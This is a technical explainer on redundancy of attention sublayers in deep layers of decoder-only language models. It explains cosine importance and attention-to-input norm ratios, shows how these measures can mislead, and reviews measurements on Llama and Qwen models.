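# Redundancy of attention sublayers in deep layers of decoder-only language models

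## Attention sublayers, the residual stream and three meanings of redundancy

A decoder-only language model is a neural network that processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next at every position. Such models, including Meta's Llama series, stack dozens of layers with the same structure. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which lets the representation of one word draw on the words before it. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that the attention sublayers in the later layers of trained models look redundant. These sublayers change the model's running representation of the text only a little, and deleting many of them lowers scores on common benchmarks only slightly. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed 32 of the 80 attention sublayers of Llama-2-70B, and average accuracy fell from 73.9% to 73.8%.

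Redundancy in deep attention sublayers is an odd finding, because attention sets these models apart from other designs. Saikumar and Varghese (2025) interpret it strongly in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, concluding that beyond a certain depth self-attention "contributes negligible token mixing in practice", meaning that it moves almost no information between positions in the text. Whether small updates justify that conclusion depends on details of how the model works.

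### From tokens to a prediction

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The original 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers; large models now use thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block is one layer of the model and has two sublayers, attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last block, an output layer turns the vector at each position into a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

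Jurafsky and Martin explain the need for attention with a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road. A fixed vector for "it" cannot represent both meanings, so the model has to bring in information from the positions of "chicken" and "road".

It does so in a few steps. At each position $i$ the sublayer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

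$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The restriction to $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so no position can attend to later ones. Each such calculation is called a head. A sublayer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix, the output projection, maps their results back to the model's width.

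Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. A head may therefore put nearly all its attention weight on one token and still copy almost nothing from it.

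The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. It widens the position's vector (fourfold in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to the original width.

### The residual stream

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage and colleagues call the vector that accumulates in this way at each token the residual stream. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, with $h_l$ for the stream that enters block $l$, a block computes:

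$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The vector $a_l$ is the attention update and $m_l$ the MLP update. Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scale factors; Llama 2 and many other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. The position of the rescaling matters for everything later. Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream but adds its output to the unnormalized stream, a design called pre-norm. Early transformers instead normalized at the output of each sublayer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes pre-norm as the consistent choice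 of modern models.

Written out over all $L$ blocks, the final stream is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. Because of this sum, researchers can study one attention sublayer by itself. They can record $a_l$ and compare it with the $h_l$ it joins. They can also set $a_l$ to zero in a trained model, which is what removal means here: the stream passes on unchanged and the MLP reads $h_l$ directly. In a network without the additive path, the same deletion would leave the next component with no input at all.

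However, each update in the sum depends on the stream that its sublayer reads, so deleting $a_{20}$ also changes $m_{20}$ and potentially every later update. The measured size of $a_{20}$ does not include these indirect effects.

### What only attention can do

Attention is the only part of the model that uses information from other positions. The MLP, the normalization and the output layer each work on one position at a time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that attention heads read the streams of the current and preceding positions, while the feedforward network treats each position independently. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with only an embedding and an output layer. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With MLPs added, it would still predict from the current token alone.

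If the attention update in a block is exactly zero at every position, that block moves nothing between tokens. The converse is false because causal attention includes the current position, so a head that attends only to its own token can write a large update without moving anything between tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this to clear old information out of the residual stream.

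A late block may make heavy use of context without mixing tokens, because whatever an early attention head copies into a token's residual stream stays there until another sublayer cancels it. An MLP thirty blocks later can still use that information, so late computation could depend on the whole text even if late attention is found to move little between tokens.

### The cost of attention

Much of the interest in this redundancy is practical. In a text of $n$ tokens, each head scores $n(n+1)/2$ pairs of positions, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that work but only doubles an MLP's. Although an attention sublayer in LLaMA-7B has about 67 million parameters and an MLP about 135 million, Saikumar and Varghese found that attention took nearly twice as long as the MLP for texts of about 3,000 tokens, and about three times as long for 7,000.

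Attention also takes up memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To avoid computing them again at every step, the software stores them in a key-value cache. Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *ShishuLM*, note that this cache grows in proportion to both the length of the text and the number of attention sublayers. Removing MLPs would therefore not shrink it. For Llama-2-13B with a batch of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, He and colleagues put the cache at 52 GB, which falls to 26 GB when 20 of the 40 attention sublayers are removed. Llama-2-70B needs only 20 GB for the same batch, although it has twice as many blocks, because groups of its heads share keys and values.

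### How researchers judge the damage

Studies of removal mostly rely on two yardsticks. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, cover it in their chapter on large language models. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

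and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens. The first LLaMA-13B scores about 5.1 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Saikumar and Varghese drove that figure into the hundreds and thousands by removing many attention sublayers at random.

The other measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly with no worked examples in its prompt. Saikumar and Varghese average it over seven benchmarks, which include yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) and school science (ARC). The intact LLaMA-13B averages 67.8%, but even a badly damaged model scores well above zero. With eight whole blocks removed at random, the model still averaged 37.0%. Its HellaSwag score was 26.4%, close to the 25% that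 guessing among four endings would yield. A drop from 68% to 52% would therefore remove about half of the intact model's lead over the damaged one.

Both numbers are averages, and most of the benchmark prompts are short. If a late attention sublayer matters only for rare tokens, or only when the relevant word is thousands of tokens back, removing it may barely change either number.

### Small-update, removable, dispensable

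In this literature, "redundant" can mean three things. An attention sublayer is small-update if the vector it adds is small relative to the residual stream. It is removable if the trained model performs about as well without it. It is dispensable if a model trained from the start without it performs as well as one trained with it. Checking for a small update only requires running the model on some sample text. Testing removability requires a benchmark run, and testing dispensability requires training a new model.

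A layer that makes only a small update may still be essential to the model. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) report that removing block 16 from the open model OLMo cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets and left the model at chance on ARC-Challenge. Yet the block appears unimportant by cosine similarity, which measures how much a vector changes direction. They also prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy that drops to zero when the layer with the smallest change is removed, however small that change is, because later layers amplify it. The OLMo block contains both attention and an MLP, so the result shows that layers with small updates are not always removable, but not how often this is true of attention sublayers alone.

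Even if an attention sublayer can be removed from a trained model with little harm, a model trained without it may perform worse. Kumar and Srinivasan trained models of 125 and 350 million parameters with no attention in the upper blocks, which is roughly where it can be removed from larger trained models. Validation perplexity got worse, but it recovered when they added enough extra MLPs to restore the original parameter count, provided that about half or more of the attention sublayers remained. The comparison is imperfect because the removal experiments used other, much bigger models. The results do show that an attention sublayer supplies processing as well as token mixing, and Kumar and Srinivasan attribute most of the damage to the lost computation.

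Harmless removal is also ambiguous because the sublayer may have had a real effect that other components can reproduce. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on single attention heads by switching one off, rescaling another in the same sublayer and measuring how much of the damage this repaired. The best substitute repaired on average 27% of the damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 44% in the 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are upper limits for this scheme, because they chose the best rescaling for each input using the intact model's output, which ordinary removal does not use.

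Whether attention sublayers can be removed also depends on what the model is used for. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that attention is more critical in embedding models, which compress a text into a single vector for search, than in models that generate text. The proposed explanation is that removing attention disrupts how the model gathers context into that vector.

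### From a small update to token mixing

Saikumar and Varghese conclude that mixing is negligible because the updates are small. This would follow if the updates were zero, but real deep-layer updates are nonzero, and they are small relative to a stream that has been growing since the first block. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute much less to the stream than the early ones, and that skipping them hardly affects the computation at later tokens. Yet skipping them changes the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping early layers does. These experiments skipped whole layers, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from attention.

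Suppose the residual stream at some token has length 100 and a deep attention sublayer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. This turns the stream by less than three degrees. The prediction may still change completely if the added vector encodes which earlier name the model must repeat next and the output layer is sensitive to that direction. But the sublayer moves no information if it adds the same vector of length 5 to every token of every text.

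## What cosine similarity and the attention-to-input norm ratio measure

For a single token, let $x$ be the residual vector that enters an attention sublayer and $u$ the attention update that the sublayer adds to it. Researchers mainly measure the size of $u$ by how far it turns $x$ or by how long it is relative to $x$. The two measures usually agree, but an update can be large by one and zero by the other, and some published conclusions about deep attention depend on treating them as the same.

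### Cosine importance

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. He and colleagues score an attention sublayer by comparing the residual vector before the update with the residual vector after it:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(x_t,\; x_t + u_t)$$

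The sum runs over all $T$ tokens of some sample text. This score, the cosine importance, is 0 if every update is zero and 1 if the sublayer rotates every vector by 90 degrees. He and colleagues used 256 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. The scores changed little when they used as few as 4 passages or as many as 1,024, or when they replaced the web text with code, mathematics or instructions.

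It matters that the sublayer's input is compared with $x + u$ and not with $u$ alone. He et al. also tried comparing the input with $u$, but that score depends only on the update's direction, not its length. When they used it to choose four attention sublayers to remove from Mistral-7B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 39.4%, compared with 65.0% when they used $x + u$.

Choosing which layers to drop by the cosine similarity between their input and output predates today's large models. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) measured this similarity only at a special token that represents the whole sentence, averaged it over a development set, and dropped the layers whose average was above a threshold.

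### Scores for whole blocks

Most work on removing layers scores a block as a unit, attention and MLP together. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called block influence, which has the same form as cosine importance but compares the stream entering block $l$ with the stream leaving it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\cos(h_{l,t},\; h_{l+1,t})\right]$$

A block's score is not the sum of its sublayers' scores, because their updates can cancel. If attention adds a vector of length 30 to a stream of length 100 and the MLP then subtracts the same vector, the block influence is zero even though both sublayers made large updates. A low block score is therefore weak evidence that the attention inside the block is redundant.

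Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself, and they measure it across $n$ consecutive blocks:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{l}\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_{l}\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

This angular distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for opposite ones. Gromov and colleagues compute it only at the final token of each sequence, because under causal attention only that token's vector depends on the entire text. They do not expect the choice between angle and cosine to matter much. For a single vector, both measures give the same ranking, since a larger angle always means a smaller cosine.

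Mean angle and mean of one minus the cosine can rank layers differently. Suppose one layer rotates every token's vector by 10 degrees, and another rotates a tenth of them by 40 degrees and the rest not at all. The first layer has the larger mean angle (10 degrees against 4), but the second has the larger mean of one minus the cosine (0.023 against 0.015). For small angles, one minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle, so a few large rotations raise its mean more than they raise the mean angle.

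In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered Euclidean distance and the dot product as alternatives to cosine similarity and rejected both. In pre-norm models, the residual vector grows longer with depth. Dot products between a layer's input and output therefore tend to be larger in deep layers, while Euclidean distances tend to be smaller in early layers, which would make the early layers look unimportant. The same problem applies to attention sublayers, because a deep update that is small relative to its input could still be longer than an early one.

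### The norm ratio, and the sign of an update

Saikumar and Varghese compare lengths directly. Their attention-to-input norm ratio for a sublayer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t \|u_t\|}{\sum_t \|x_t\|}$$

The "input" in "attention-to-input norm ratio" is the unnormalized residual vector, not the normalized copy that the sublayer receives. Csordás and colleagues measure nearly the same quantity, but they take the ratio $\|u_t\|/\|x_t\|$ at each token and then average the ratios.

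A ratio of lengths contains nothing about direction, so Csordás and colleagues add a second measurement, the cosine between the update and the residual vector:

$$c = \cos(x, u) = \frac{x \cdot u}{\|x\|\,\|u\|}$$

The cosine similarity $c$ compares the sublayer's input $x$ with its output $u$, whereas the cosine in the importance score compares $x$ with $x + u$. Csordás and colleagues interpret $c$ by its sign. If the model stores features (pieces of information) as mutually perpendicular directions, a positive $c$ suggests that the sublayer strengthens features already in the stream. A negative $c$ suggests that it erases some of them, and a value near zero suggests that it adds something new.

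They add two caveats. Models may represent more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions, in which case the features cannot all be perpendicular. A sublayer may also erase one feature and write another in the same update, in which case the sign of $c$ does not show the new feature. For example, an update with a component of −3 along the residual vector and 4 perpendicular to it has length 5 and a $c$ of −0.6. The negative sign suggests erasing, although the larger component is new.

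A cosine near zero is also weaker evidence of a new feature than the interpretation implies. Two random directions in 8,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so an update of pure noise would look the same as a new feature. An average over tokens can also be near zero if the sublayer strengthens existing features at some tokens and erases them at others.

### How the two measures are linked

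For a single token, let $r$ be $\|u\|/\|x\|$. Then $x \cdot u = rc\,\|x\|^2$, which gives

$$x \cdot (x+u) = \|x\|^2(1 + rc), \qquad \|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2(1 + 2rc + r^2)$$

and therefore

$$\cos(x, x+u) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

When $r$ is small, one over the square root is approximately $1 - rc - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}r^2c^2$. Multiplying this by $1 + rc$ and dropping powers of $r$ above the second makes the terms in $rc$ cancel. What remains is

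$$1 - \cos(x, x+u) \approx \frac{r^2(1 - c^2)}{2}$$

The quantity $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is the length of the part of $u$ perpendicular to $x$, which is the only part that turns the vector, divided by the length of $x$. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) state the same result as a theorem, that one minus the cosine is about half the squared ratio of the perpendicular part's length to the original vector's length. They found that this approximation is accurate for most layers but not for the first and last, where similarity is lower and the assumption of a small perturbation fails.

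Three values of $r$ illustrate the formula. They are roughly those that Saikumar and Varghese report for the first, middle and last attention sublayers of the 40-block LLaMA-13B. All figures come from the exact formula, and the angles and angular distances assume that the update is perpendicular to the residual vector.

| $r$ | Angle turned, $c = 0$ | Angular distance, $c = 0$ | Importance, $c = 0$ | Importance, $c = 0.5$ | Importance, $c = -0.5$ |
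|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 54.5° | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| 0.08 | 4.6° | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Between the middle and the last sublayer, the ratio $r$ falls by a factor of less than four, but the importance at $c = 0$ falls by a factor of thirteen because it depends on the square of $r$. Plots of cosine importance therefore exaggerate the contrast between middle and deep attention compared with plots of $r$. The heat maps in He et al. (2024) use a color scale from 0 to 0.3. An update 8% as long as the residual vector would have an importance of about one hundredth of that scale's maximum, which a reader could not distinguish from zero.

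The last two columns show that the sign of the update has a smaller effect. An update that partly erases the stream turns it further than an equally long update that partly strengthens it, because erasing also shortens the vector. At $r = 0.3$, the importance is 0.044 for the erasing update and 0.025 for the strengthening one. If sublayers switch from erasing to strengthening partway up a model, as Csordás and colleagues report for the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, cosine importance can fall at that point even if the updates stay the same length.

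The formula also explains why another score, the relative magnitude $\|u/(x+u)\|$, works well. Men and colleagues found it highly competitive with block influence. If this score is read as a ratio of lengths, it equals $r/\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$. When $c$ is zero, this is the sine of the angle through which the update turns the vector, while block influence is one minus the cosine of that angle. Both increase with $r$, so they rank single tokens identically when updates are perpendicular. The rankings can differ only because some updates are not perpendicular or because the scores are averaged over tokens.

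### A cosine near one does not make the update vanish

Saikumar and Varghese start from the observation that cosine importance approaches zero in deep attention sublayers, and they conclude that the updates themselves approach zero. Their argument has two steps. As $\cos(x, x+u)$ approaches 1, they write, the length of $x+u$ must approach the length of $x$, and the dot product $x \cdot u$ must approach zero. They then invoke the reverse triangle inequality,

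$$\big|\,\|x+u\| - \|x\|\,\big| \le \|u\|$$

and infer that, since the left side goes to zero, $\|u\|$ must go to zero too.

The first step fails for updates parallel to the residual vector. If $u = x$, then $x + u = 2x$, so the cosine is 1 and the importance is 0, yet $r$ is 1 because the update is as long as the vector it joins. Neither of the two supposed requirements holds, since the length has doubled and the dot product of $x$ and $u$ is $\|x\|^2$. The cosine is also 1 and the importance 0 for $u = kx$ with any $k$ greater than −1.

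The second step uses the inequality backwards. It states that the change in length is at most $\|u\|$, which puts a floor under $\|u\|$ and no ceiling over it. An update that swings $x$ through 60 degrees without changing its length is itself as long as $x$, and the left side of the inequality is zero. (The two requirements of the first step would suffice if they both held, because $\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2x\cdot u + \|u\|^2$. The cosine alone does not deliver them.)

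A high cosine shows only that the part of the update $u$ perpendicular to $x$ is small relative to $x + u$. To turn $x$ through an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees, $u$ must be at least $\sin\theta$ times as long as $x$. An importance of 0.003 therefore means that the update is at least 7.7% as long as the residual vector, with no upper limit on its length.

A small ratio does imply low importance. If $r$ is below 1, the sine of the angle between $x$ and $x+u$ can be at most $r$, so an update with $r = 0.08$ cannot have an importance above about 0.0032. Men and colleagues use this inference when they bound the cosine from below using the lengths of the vectors. In a later derivation, Saikumar and Varghese use the looser bound $1 - \cos(x, x+u) \le r$, which is correct for $r$ up to 1, and deep attention sublayers are well inside that range. They say the bound holds for any update, but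 it fails for $u = -1.5x$, which reverses the vector and makes the left side 2 and the right side 1.5.

The faulty derivation matters less because Saikumar and Varghese also measure $r$ without using the cosine and find it small in late sublayers. This supports the claim that the update is small relative to the input, but "the update vanishes" is still too strong for a ratio of 0.08. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, use milder wording, listing the "low representational magnitude of attention outputs" among the causes of redundancy.

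A purely parallel update such as $u = x$ would barely affect what the next sublayer computes, because RMSNorm rescales $2x$ and $x$ to the same vector. But it would double the length of the residual stream, so each later sublayer's update would turn the stream only about half as far. The parallel update thus increases the weight of what is already in the stream relative to later updates. *SimDiff* (2026) pairs a cosine score for each layer with a separate measure of how much the layer changes its input, and such a pair can distinguish $u = x$ from $u = 0$.

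### Why $r$ is not attention's share of the MLP's input

After the attention sublayer, the MLP in the same block receives $x + u$. Saikumar and Varghese describe $r$ as the fraction of this input's norm that self-attention contributes, and conclude that in the last layers attention supplies less than 10% while over 90% comes through the residual path. This is correct only if the norms of $x$ and $u$ add up to the norm of $x + u$, which happens only when they point in the same direction.

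Adding a perpendicular update of length 8 to a residual vector of length 100 gives a vector of length 100.3, not 108. In the first sublayer of LLaMA-13B, the attention-to-input norm ratio $r$ is about 1.4, so reading it as a fraction would give 140%.

One way to define shares that do add up to one is to project both vectors onto the direction of their sum. Attention's share is then

$$\frac{u \cdot (x+u)}{\|x+u\|^2} = \frac{rc + r^2}{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

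For $r = 0.08$, this share is 0.6% if the update is perpendicular to the residual vector, 4.3% if $c$ is 0.5 and −3.6% if $c$ is −0.5. Its sign depends on the angle, so it is a poor guide to how much an MLP depends on attention. The 8% given by $r$ is no better as a guide, but it has a clear meaning as a ratio of two lengths.

The residual path also carries attention output, since $x$ includes the updates of every earlier attention sublayer. The MLP reads $x + u$ only after a normalization that multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor. In a two-dimensional stream with $x = (100, 0)$ and $u = (0, 5)$, the update turns the stream by 2.9 degrees. If the learned factors are 0.1 for the first dimension and 1 for the second, the vector that reaches the MLP points along $(10, 5)$, and attention has turned it by 26.6 degrees. This example is extreme, but it shows that a measurement on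 the unnormalized stream can understate how much attention changes the MLP's input. The measurement can also overstate the change if the update lies in dimensions with small factors.

### Averaging over tokens

Two groups can record the same updates in the same model and publish different ratios, because dividing two sums is not the same as averaging many divisions. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. One has a residual vector of length 1,000 and receives an update of length 1. The other 99 have residual vectors of length 10 and receive updates of length 3. Saikumar and Varghese's formula gives

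$$\frac{1 + 99 \times 3}{1000 + 99 \times 10} = \frac{298}{1990} \approx 0.15$$

whereas Csordás and colleagues' average of the ratios gives

$$\frac{0.001 + 99 \times 0.3}{100} \approx 0.30$$

The second figure is close to the ratio for 99 of the 100 tokens, while the first is not close to the ratio for any token. A ratio of sums weights each token's ratio by the length of its residual vector, so the single long vector here has about half of the total weight. In many trained models, the vector at the first position is far longer than the others, and a model's $r$ can then look small mainly because of that one position. Cosine importance gives every token equal weight, as the mean of ratios does, and with perpendicular updates it would be 0.042 in this example.

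Weighting tokens equally can, however, hide large updates that occur at only a few tokens. For example, one attention sublayer might add an update as long as the residual vector at one token in a hundred and 5% as long at the rest, while another adds an update 9% as long at every token. If all these updates are perpendicular to the residual vector, both sublayers have a cosine importance of about 0.004, even though the first might be vital at the few tokens where its update is large.

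Csordás and colleagues skipped layers and recorded the maximum effect on later layers over all tokens and prompts, because some late layers might matter only rarely, when a deep computation requires them. The *Demystifying* paper by He and colleagues reports the minimum and maximum similarity at each layer alongside the mean. A mean can hide rare effects, but a single outlier token can determine a maximum. *SimDiff* addresses the same trade-off with two measures of change. The one based on squared differences is highly sensitive to outliers, while the one based on absolute differences reflects a layer's routine contribution.

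Hinostroza and colleagues conclude more broadly that cosine similarity often misrepresents a layer's importance. That is a claim about performance, so it needs evidence from removing layers. The averaging examples follow from the definitions alone, and they mean that a reader should know how an author averaged before comparing one model's deep sublayers with another's.

### How small updates add up

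No score for a single sublayer measures how its update relates to the updates of other sublayers. Saikumar and Varghese call the updates from the eighteen attention sublayers beyond layer 22 of LLaMA-13B negligible. Suppose each update is 8% as long as the residual vector, which is about the lowest ratio they report. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the residual vector stays fixed at length 1 and that all eighteen updates are perpendicular to it.

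If the updates are also perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add, so their sum has length $0.08\sqrt{18} \approx 0.34$ and turns the residual vector by about 19 degrees. If they all point in the same direction, their sum has length $18 \times 0.08 = 1.44$ and turns the residual vector by about 55 degrees. Eighteen sublayers with cosine importance scores of 0.003 each therefore have a joint score of 0.05 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, which is slightly above the table's value for the first attention sublayer. The updates can also cancel, with nine adding a vector and nine subtracting it, and then the joint score is zero.

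In a real model, the residual stream changes as the MLPs add their own updates between attention sublayers, and each attention update depends on the updates before it. Still, the range from 0 to 55 degrees shows that we can infer little about the sublayers' joint contribution from their eighteen separate ratios.

Several groups have measured similarity over longer stretches of layers, either for this reason or to remove a run of layers. Gromov and colleagues measure angular distance across any number of consecutive blocks, and Chen, Hu and colleagues look for the run of $n$ layers whose input and output are most similar. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) combines the similarities at every separation between layers into one number and treats block influence as the special case where the separation is one.

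All of these compare complete residual streams, so they mix the contribution of attention with that of the MLPs. Measuring attention alone would require summing the recorded attention updates of the late blocks for each token and comparing the norm of the sum with that of the stream. This cannot be calculated from the separate values of $r$, because they omit the angles between the updates.

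## How attention updates change with depth in pretrained models

Researchers have measured attention updates in several families of open-weight models. In nearly all of them, updates are very large relative to the residual stream in the first layer and much smaller in the second half of the network. The updates shrink more abruptly in some models than in others, and in at least one, Qwen 3 32B, the later layers change the stream more than the early ones do.

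### The falling ratio in Llama models

The most detailed figures for attention alone come from LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Saikumar and Varghese ran 1,024 token sequences through it and computed the attention-to-input norm ratio $r$ at every layer. The last column of the table gives $\arcsin r$, the largest angle by which an update of that relative length could turn a residual vector.

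| Attention sublayer | $r$ | Largest possible turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.4 | any angle |
| 2 to 4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 24° to 30° |
| 5 to 16 | about 0.3 | 17° |
| 23 to 40 | below 0.15 | under 9° |
| 40 | about 0.08 | 5° |

The ratio falls in steps, though Saikumar and Varghese call this a monotonic decay. It drops steeply over the first few layers, then stays near 0.3 for twelve layers. It at least halves between layers 16 and 23 (40% to 58% of the way up the network) and declines slowly after that.

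Csordás and colleagues found a similar drop in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The updates stay a fairly steady fraction of the stream through the first half of the network. They shrink sharply around the middle, attention updates most of all, and grow again in the last few layers. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B have the same drop near the middle. The largest of these models has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, so the drop seems to depend on relative depth rather than on a fixed number of layers.

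Csordás and colleagues also plotted the lengths used to compute the ratios. The residual stream grows rapidly with depth, while the sublayer outputs grow more slowly. The ratio can therefore fall even if deep attention sublayers do not write shorter vectors. If the stream became 3.75 times as long between two layers and the attention updates kept the same length, $r$ would fall from 0.3 to 0.08. Saikumar and Varghese claim that deep attention sublayers learn to "mute" their own output, but the ratio cannot distinguish a muted sublayer from one that writes as much as before into a longer stream.

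### From erasing to strengthening

The updates also change direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between an update and the residual vector it is added to is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few layers and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it switches sharply to positive, at about the depth where the updates shrink. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them.

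Successive residual streams show much less of this. In the same model, the cosine between the streams entering neighboring layers is very high everywhere and often close to 1. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high cosines to anisotropy, the tendency of transformer vectors to crowd into a narrow range of directions. But adding each layer's update to the stream could produce them without any crowding. If a layer adds a perpendicular update 30% as long as the stream, the cosine between its input and output is still 0.96.

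Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found where the sign changes in twelve models of the Qwen 2.5 family. At each layer they averaged the cosines for the attention update, the MLP update and the sum of the two. They define the effective depth as the layer where this average turns from negative to positive. The twelve models include base models, models tuned to follow instructions (instruct), and versions trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs to write long chains of reasoning. The table gives the effective depth on GSM8K, counting layers from zero, with the share of total depth in brackets. The 1.5B and 7B base models are specialized for mathematics.

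| Size | Layers | Base | Instruct | Reasoning-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 20 (0.75) | 16 (0.61) |
| 7B | 28 | 11 (0.43) | 20 (0.75) | 16 (0.61) |
| 14B | 48 | 30 (0.65) | 32 (0.69) | 30 (0.65) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 46 (0.73) | 42 (0.67) |

Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement on HellaSwag and on problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest. Of the 36 results, 35 lie between 56% and 75% of total depth, so in this family the change comes closer to two-thirds of the way up than to the middle. Training on long chains of reasoning does not move the change later. In all four instruct models, the change comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. It comes earlier on the AIME problems than on GSM8K, although the AIME problems are the hardest, so the shift does not follow difficulty.

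Hu and colleagues conclude from these results that the share of effective layers stays stable as models grow. The evidence is limited because the four model sizes cover only three depths, as the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. The deepest models also switch somewhat later than the others, at 70% of total depth on average compared with 62% to 64%.

Estimates of effective depth also depend heavily on the measure. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer directly to the residual stream at intermediate layers. They defined effective depth as the layer where the five likeliest tokens start to overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. By this measure, effective depth is 86% to 97% of total depth. With a related measure, based on the difference between the intermediate and final probability distributions, the effective depth of one reasoning-distilled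 model was layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) plots the size and direction of whole-layer updates in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models. It reports that in most of the pretrained models, later updates become smaller and point increasingly along the residual stream. Middle-layer updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the erasing phase that Csordás and colleagues describe may be weak or absent in some models.

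If deep attention updates mainly lengthen vectors already in the stream, they are less likely to add new information from other tokens. Their alignment with the stream therefore adds to the evidence for redundancy from their small size, but only weakly, because an update can have a fairly high cosine with the stream and still be mostly perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.5, the perpendicular part is 87% as long as the whole update.

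### Attention compared with the MLP

In 2024, He and colleagues mapped the cosine importance of every attention sublayer and MLP in a 32-layer model on four datasets: web text (C4), general instructions (LIMA), coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) and mathematics problems (MathInstruct). On all four, the deep sublayers of both kinds tend to score very low, except for the last ones, and many attention sublayers in the middle and late layers score far below the MLPs.

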